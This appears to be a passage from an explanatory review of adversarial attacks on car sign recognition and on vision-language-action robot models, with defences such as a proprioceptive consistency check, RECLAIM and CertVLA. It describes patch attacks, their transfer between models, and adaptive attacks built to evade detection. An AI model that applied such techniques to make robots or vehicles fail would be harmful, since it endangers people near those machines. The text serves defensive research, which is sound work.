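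The redesigned attacks also reveal a weakness in SysHA. One of them made the car drive through the stop sign in every run at 56 kilometres an hour. The detector found the sign in every frame between 5 and 10 metres, but by then the car was too close to stop. SysHA would still be close to zero for this attack, because a car with memory would display the sign before passing it.

SysAA has the same weakness. In ten simulated drives by Ma and colleagues, the SIB false sign never made the car stop, because the software recognised it only from close up. Their own pattern worked from about 30 metres and made the car stop every time.

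### Testing a car from the outside

Tests on finished cars can show whether a particular pattern fools a system that people drive. An attacker can also run these tests without knowing how the software works. Wang and colleagues needed a little over two hours per car to test up to 14 signs three times each. Someone with the same model of car and more time could keep trying patterns until one worked.

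The tests on cars measured only what appeared on the display, but some cars also respond to the signs they detect. *Benchmarking Tesla's Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control* (2025) describes a Tesla feature that slows the car when it detects a stop sign and stops it at the line. The study of the four cars doesn't show whether any of them would have driven through a junction, or how far ahead the sign would have had to appear for the car to stop.

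Outsiders also can't see which other information a car uses. According to Mazda's manual, speed limits can come from the navigation system as well as the camera. Wang and colleagues put up temporary signs on a roof, so map data probably didn't affect their results. On a public road, a map might supply a speed limit that an attacker had hidden, or contradict a false one, but the tests don't show which source the car would use.

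The cause of the one car's weakness is also unknown. Wang and colleagues suggest that its manufacturer may have tuned recognition to avoid false alarms or be using an older vision model, but they couldn't inspect the software. They reported the results to the manufacturers of all four cars and agreed not to publish which model was which. Owners therefore can't tell whether their car is the vulnerable one, and other researchers can't check whether an update has fixed it.

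## Robot arms steered by vision-language-action models

Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model (VLA), a single neural network that takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the bread in the basket" and outputs the robot's next movements. A car's driving software usually detects objects in camera images, tracks them and plans a path before it moves the car, so a defence can check these intermediate results. A VLA produces no list of objects whose size or motion a defence could check.

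Most VLAs have three parts. An image encoder divides the picture into a grid of small squares, called tokens, and describes each with a long list of numbers, its features. A second encoder does the same for the words of the instruction. A large language model combines the two and produces an action. For a typical arm, the action is seven numbers that set the movement and rotation of the hand and the position of the gripper. The arm moves, the camera takes a new picture and the cycle repeats. A wrong movement changes the next picture, so errors can build up.

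*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of robots and other agents built on large AI models, lists 58 attacks, 29 of them on perception and sensors. Researchers usually test such attacks on LIBERO, a simulator with four groups of ten tasks. Spatial varies the layout, Object varies the objects, Goal varies the aim, and Long contains tasks with several stages. A run succeeds only if the robot finishes the task, so the tests are end-to-end, though simulated.

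### Why one patch can spoil many tasks

*Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) describes EDPA, an attack that uses patches covering about 5 percent of the camera image. It needs access only to the model's encoders. The patches change the image features as much as possible and disrupt the match between the image and the instruction. EDPA raised the average failure rate of OpenVLA, a widely used open model, from 25 to 100 percent. A patch optimised on the Spatial tasks alone also made OpenVLA fail every run in the other three task groups.

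One likely reason is that the robot's own arm appears in nearly every training picture. Xu, Koh and colleagues noticed that the finished patches looked rather like robot arms, although the attack was not designed to produce that resemblance. They suspect that the encoder has overfitted to the arm's appearance, so anything arm-like strongly affects its features. This hypothesis fits the results for another model, π0, whose training included wrist-camera pictures from the start. Its failure rate rose only from 15 to 46 percent.

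A patch can also work on a model that the attacker has never had access to, because developers often start from the same public model and fine-tune it for their own robot. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that a linear formula could predict about 65 percent of the variation in one model's image features from another's. A patch that greatly changes the first model's features in the ways this formula captures will tend to change the second model's features too. Using only OpenVLA, they made a patch that cut a different model's success rate from 98 to 6 percent.

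However, that second model was descended from OpenVLA. When the researchers made the patch with a version of OpenVLA trained on real-world instead of simulated pictures, it also did less damage, leaving a success rate of 40 percent. Patches transfer even less well to models with a different design. When Xu, Koh and colleagues made EDPA patches using only the public base models, the patches raised OpenVLA's failure rate by 50 percentage points but π0's by only 9.

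Even a patch of random noise raised OpenVLA's failure rate from 25 to 47 percent in the same study, and from 23 to 50 percent in *VLAGuard* (2026). A defence that only reduces the effect of an optimised patch to that of random noise therefore still leaves a robot that often fails.

### Comparing the arm's real position with the model's image features

In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, Wang, Li and Xu (2026) examined what several of these patches do inside the encoder. Some produce arm-like features at the patch's own location. The patch from *When Robots Obey the Patch* does this even though it doesn't look like an arm to a person. Another attack, VLA-Hijack, instead weakens the features of the real arm. In both cases, the image features no longer show the arm where it is.

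A patch can't move the arm, though, and sensors in the joints measure the arm's posture without using the camera. This kind of measurement is called proprioception. The defence, published in November 2026, compares the two sources at each step:

1. The software takes points on the surface of the wrist, palm and gripper from the manufacturer's 3D data, and uses the joint angles to calculate where each point is.
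2. It projects these points into the picture, using the camera's calibrated position and lens. Every token that contains a point belongs to the expected arm region.
3. It compares each token's features with two reference distributions, one for the arm and one for the background, calculated from 1,000 attack-free pictures per task group. The better a token fits the arm and the worse it fits the background, the more weight *w* it gets. The weights add up to 1.
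4. It measures how far the weight lies from the expected region.

The last step gives the discrepancy

*D* = √(Σ *w*ₖ × *d*ₖ²)

where *d*ₖ is the distance from token *k* to the nearest token in the expected region. *D* is therefore a kind of average distance between the place where the arm should appear and the places where the features resemble an arm. Suppose 95 percent of the weight lies in the expected region and 5 percent lies two squares away. *D* is then √(0.05 × 4) = 0.45 squares. If a patch eight squares away attracts half of the weight, *D* rises to √(0.5 × 64) = 5.7.

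Wang, Li and Xu set the alarm threshold without using any attacks. They put random noise patches on ordinary training pictures and chose a value that fewer than 5 percent of these pictures exceeded.

#### Masking the suspicious region

After an alarm, the software finds the pixels that contribute most to *D* by calculating how much *D* would change if each pixel changed slightly. It averages this over 16 noisy copies of the picture for a steadier result. The real arm also affects *D* strongly, so the software leaves out the region where the arm should be and ranks the remaining tokens.

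It then masks the highest-ranked token and recalculates *D*, continuing down the list until *D* falls below the threshold or it reaches a set limit. Masking acts on the encoder's attention weights, which determine how much each token contributes to the features of the others, and a masked token contributes nothing. The robot can then continue its task, as a drone does under a recovery controller, but it doesn't need a second controller.

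Wang, Li and Xu call the method lightweight but give no running times. The check uses only features that the encoder already calculates. During an attack, the software must also run the 16 gradient calculations and another pass through the encoder for every token it masks.

#### Detection and false alarms

The researchers report detection as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked picture scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Across the four task groups, the check averaged between 0.97 and 1.00 for each of eight attacks on OpenVLA, and 0.95 to 1.00 for each of four attacks on π0.

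Five older defences that use only the image often came close to the new check on the patches, and one did slightly better on π0. They did much worse when the researchers added an ordinary-looking second robot arm to the scene. On OpenVLA, four of the five scored between 0.50 and 0.53 and the best scored 0.78, compared with 0.97 for the new check. The second arm looks normal, so only the joint sensors can show that it isn't the robot's own.

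At the chosen threshold, the check detected 98 percent of attacked pictures on OpenVLA and 94 percent on π0, with false alarms on 1.7 and 0.9 percent of normal pictures, respectively. At the higher rate, a robot taking five pictures a second would get a false alarm about every 12 seconds. This is tolerable because each alarm only masks a few squares of the picture instead of stopping the arm, and the success rate without an attack stayed the same.

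The method depends on accurate camera calibration. If someone knocks the camera, the expected region moves to the wrong place in the picture. Turning the view by only five degrees changed the scores enough for the software to distinguish them from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.95. The scores can therefore help detect a displaced camera, but masking parts of the picture won't correct the displacement.

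#### Task success in simulation and on a real arm

The table shows average success over the four task groups, with 100 runs per group:

| Attack | OpenVLA, no defence | OpenVLA, with defence | π0, no defence | π0, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 68% | 92% | 92% |
| EDPA | 0% | 62% | 82% | 92% |
| Patch from *When Robots Obey the Patch* | 0% | 63% | 76% | 92% |
| VLA-Hijack | 2% | 62% | 21% | 89% |
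| Second robot arm | 4% | 60% | 45% | 83% |

Four other attacks, which work only on OpenVLA, reduced its success rate to 5 percent or less, and the defence raised it back to between 60 and 65 percent. OpenVLA fails about a third of the tasks even when it is not attacked, which accounts for most of the remaining failures.

In the physical test, OpenVLA controlled a real arm that had to put a yellow duck into a blue bowl. It succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without an attack, 5 of 20 with a patch in view, and 16 of 20 with the patch and the defence. The software detected the attack in all 20 attacked trials. The defence clearly improved the success rate, but the test covered one task, one model and one attack, and 16 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true success rate of about 56 to 94 percent.

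### Attackers who know about the consistency check

Wang, Li and Xu tried two adaptive attacks, both based on UADA, an existing attack that drives the robot's actions as far as possible from the correct ones. The first added a penalty for changing the features of the real arm. The second assumed full knowledge of the defence and added a penalty for the discrepancy *D*. A weight λ set the strength of the penalty.

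With a small λ, the patch still disrupted the robot, but the check detected it. A large λ made the patch harder to detect but reduced its effect to about that of random noise. No value in between let the patch both disrupt the robot and evade the check. This supports the idea that these patches work by disturbing how the encoder represents the arm, because preventing that disturbance removed most of the damage.

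The test is still narrow, because both attacks were variants of UADA and the researchers ran them only on OpenVLA and the Spatial tasks. UADA is one of the attacks that create a phantom arm, so adding a penalty to it mainly shows that this kind of attack becomes difficult. Tramèr and colleagues found that successful adaptive attacks usually had to be designed specifically for each defence. A more demanding test would start with an attack that doesn't create a phantom arm, then add the penalty for *D*.

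An attacker might also evade detection by choosing where to put the patch. Wang, Li and Xu moved each patch to 50 places and found that detection still worked one to three squares from the arm. But a sticker on the gripper itself would fall inside the expected region, where *d* is zero and the software never applies a mask. The attacker would have to reach the robot to put it there, and Wang, Li and Xu report no test of this case.

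#### Changing how the model represents the target object

The researchers acknowledge that their check can't stop every attack on object perception. If a patch makes the robot reach for the wrong place while the features of its arm stay normal, *D* stays small.

*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch attack that shifts the model's attention away from the objects named in the instruction and pushes the arm towards jerky movements. The attacker observes only the first 40 frames of a task, then fixes one patch for the rest of it. With the patch, OpenVLA failed in 72 to 90 percent of runs, depending on the task group. The attack also significantly reduced task success on real robots.

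Nobody has tested the consistency check against this attack. The patch might disturb the arm's features as a side effect, which would expose it. Wang, Li and Xu argue that attacks on objects need detailed knowledge of the task and may not transfer well to other tasks. That makes them less convenient for an attacker, but 40 frames is not much to observe. Someone who wants to disrupt a single robot on a production line may not need a patch that works elsewhere.

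#### Patches that look ordinary

Another recent attack hides the pattern in a natural-looking picture. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) use a diffusion model, an AI that generates pictures, to alter a harmless image while keeping it realistic. In one version, the attacker can't inspect the robot's model and can only send it pictures and instructions and record the actions it returns. This can take about 200,000 queries per patch. The patches made OpenVLA fail in 86 percent of simulated runs, compared with 40 percent for the unaltered image. A printed patch froze a real robot arm until someone removed the patch.

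Defences that search for unusual textures may well miss such a patch. The consistency check doesn't rely on the patch looking odd, as the test with the second arm showed. It would detect this attack only if the patch also disturbs the arm's features, and nobody has published a test of that.

### Retraining the image encoder

Xu, Koh and colleagues also proposed a defence against their own attack, which changes the encoder instead of checking its output. They keep a copy of the original encoder, *E*₀, and train a new one, *E*, to minimise

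½ × |*E*(clean) − *E*₀(clean)|² + ½ × |*E*(patched) − *E*₀(clean)|²

The first term keeps the new encoder's features for a normal picture close to the old ones, so the rest of the model still works without retraining. The second term trains the encoder to give a patched picture the features it would have had without the patch. The attack keeps producing new patches during training, and the researchers restart it from random noise every 1,000 steps so that the encoder doesn't learn to ignore only one pattern.

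This adds no delay while the robot is working, and the failure rate without an attack rose only from 25 to 27 percent. Random noise became almost harmless, which could be useful even in a workplace without attackers. The benefit was much smaller against optimised patches. EDPA still caused failure in 39 percent of runs on Spatial tasks and 91 percent on Long ones. UADA, which the training had not included, caused failure in 78 percent of runs on average. The researchers don't state whether they optimised new test patches against the retrained encoder, as an adaptive attacker would.

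### Trying out repairs during the task

*RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, November 2026) repairs the image before it reaches the model and leaves the model unchanged. The method finds regions of the image that persistently attract the model's attention. It uses the robot's joint angles and camera calibration to discount attention explained by the arm and gripper, since the model is supposed to attend to those.

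A region that attracts the model's attention could be an attacker's patch or the cup the robot has to pick up. RECLAIM therefore tries up to nine edits, such as greying out, blurring or filling in from the surroundings, on each of at most five regions. It runs the model on each edited picture and prefers the edit that most reduces attention to the region while making the predicted action less uncertain. The software rejects the repair unless a second type of edit leaves the model's attention to the rest of the scene about the same. Otherwise, it keeps the chosen edit for up to 20 steps, then tests it again alongside new candidates.

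In simulation, RECLAIM raised OpenVLA's success rate under the UADA attack from zero to 53 percent, compared with 69 percent without an attack or defence. Under the EDPA attack, the success rate was 54 percent with RECLAIM, 62 percent with the consistency check and 34 percent with the retrained encoder. The three studies placed the patches differently, so small differences mean little. On a second model, NORA, RECLAIM raised success under attack only from 37 to 40 percent.

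The repairs also reduce success on long tasks. Without any attack, success on the Long group fell from 50 to 30 percent. With a plain grey square in view, which had not reduced success before the repairs, it fell from 53 to 28 percent.

The defence raised the average decision time from 265 to 549 milliseconds. Most decisions took about as long as before, but every twentieth step, when the software tested the candidates, took almost six seconds. A simulator can be paused for that long, but a real arm would have to stand still or keep moving on an old decision while the scene changed.

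Zhu and colleagues do not report testing RECLAIM against an attacker who knew about it. Such an attacker could try to make a patch that spreads its influence more evenly, so that no region stands out, or place the patch next to the arm, where the software gives attention less weight.

### A certificate that holds for every patch up to a certain size

The results so far describe particular attacks, and a better one could always appear. A certified defence comes with a proof that covers every attack within stated limits. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach from image classifiers, which choose one label, to robots, which produce a continuous series of movements.

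The proof relies on masks that cover parts of the picture. Nobody knows where the patch is, so the software uses a grid of overlapping masks, spaced closely enough that at least one of them must hide the whole patch. If the masks are *M* pixels wide and *s* pixels apart, this works for any patch up to

*P* = *M* − *s* + 1

pixels wide. Masks 75 pixels wide and 38 pixels apart, for example, cover any patch of up to 38 pixels.

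The software applies one mask, *i*, and records the action *A*ᵢ that the model predicts. It then adds every possible second mask *j* in turn and records the action *A*ᵢⱼ. If all these actions are close to *A*ᵢ, the robot carries out *A*ᵢ. "Close" means that, for every *j*,

distance(*A*ᵢⱼ, *A*ᵢ) / *Q*ᵢⱼ ≤ τ

where *Q*ᵢⱼ is how much the action normally varies for that pair of masks and τ is the tolerance. If any second mask changes the action too much, the software moves on to the next first mask.

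One of the second masks must have hidden the patch completely, so the patch couldn't influence the corresponding action, and *A*ᵢ is close to that action. This holds whatever is printed on the patch, even if the attacker knows the whole defence. If every decision in a run passes, the run gets a certificate.

#### What the certificate assumes

The proof covers one connected region per camera image, up to the size limit, so it doesn't cover two stickers that are far apart. The limit applies to the patch's size in the image, so a sticker can exceed it as a wrist camera moves closer.

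Being close to an attack-free action also doesn't guarantee that the robot completes its task, because that action comes from a picture with two parts masked, and the masks may have covered the cup. Lu, Peng and colleagues can guarantee success only by assuming that the task always succeeds when every action stays within the tolerance. They support this assumption with experiments on masked pictures, but the certificate doesn't prove it.

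The researchers set the tolerance so that at least half of attack-free runs should pass. A looser tolerance would certify more runs but permit actions that differ more from the attack-free ones.

#### Results and computing cost

| Model, in simulation with patches | Tasks completed | Completed with a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, fine-tuned on masked pictures | 94% | 83% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, a faster successor | 94% | 94% |
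| π0 | 84% | 62% |
| π0.5, a successor to π0 | 91% | 77% |

The last column counts certified successes under the attacks that the researchers tried, so the success rate under other attacks could be lower. A different patch could make more decisions fail the test, and when a decision fails, the robot continues with its best guess and the run loses its certificate. The certificate is useful in practice because the software can detect when its guarantee ends, and a cautious operator could have the robot stop there.

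In the physical test, π0.5 controlled a real arm for ten trials per condition. The robot succeeded in nine trials without an attack, four with a patch, and six with the patch and the defence. Three of those six successes were certified. A gain of two successes in ten trials is weak evidence that the defence works.

The method needs a lot of computation because it uses many masks. With the 8-by-8 grid of masks that the researchers used in some tests, even a decision that passes at the first attempt takes 66 predictions. Zhu and colleagues measured 265 milliseconds per prediction for OpenVLA, so 66 predictions would take about 17 seconds if they ran one after another. Running them in parallel would be faster but would need more computing power. If the first masks fail, the method can need thousands of predictions.

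### Light, lasers and sound

Attackers can target a robot's sensors directly, without putting anything in front of the robot. According to *Phantom Menace* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), they can disturb cameras and microphones with lasers, electromagnetic interference and ultrasound. The researchers tested VLAs against these attacks using a procedure they call Real-Sim-Real, which links attacks on real sensors with large-scale tests in simulation. How vulnerable a robot was depended on both the model and the task.

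These attacks violate assumptions behind the patch defences. Interference that distorts the whole picture leaves no single region to mask or repair, and it exceeds any size limit that CertVLA could certify. The consistency check might still raise an alarm if the arm's features disappeared, but masking would not help. A false spoken command is harder still to defend against, because the camera picture would be genuine and the arm would appear where the joint sensors place it.

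Lu, Chen and colleagues trained the models on disturbed inputs and report that this made them more robust without reducing their normal performance. Such training can have side effects that an overall success rate may not show. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) disrupted VLAs with carefully chosen lighting, then applied adversarial training, the usual remedy. The retrained models performed better under the lighting but could no longer distinguish colours. A robot using such a model might still pick up a duck and put it in a bowl, but it couldn't reliably choose the yellow duck or the blue bowl.
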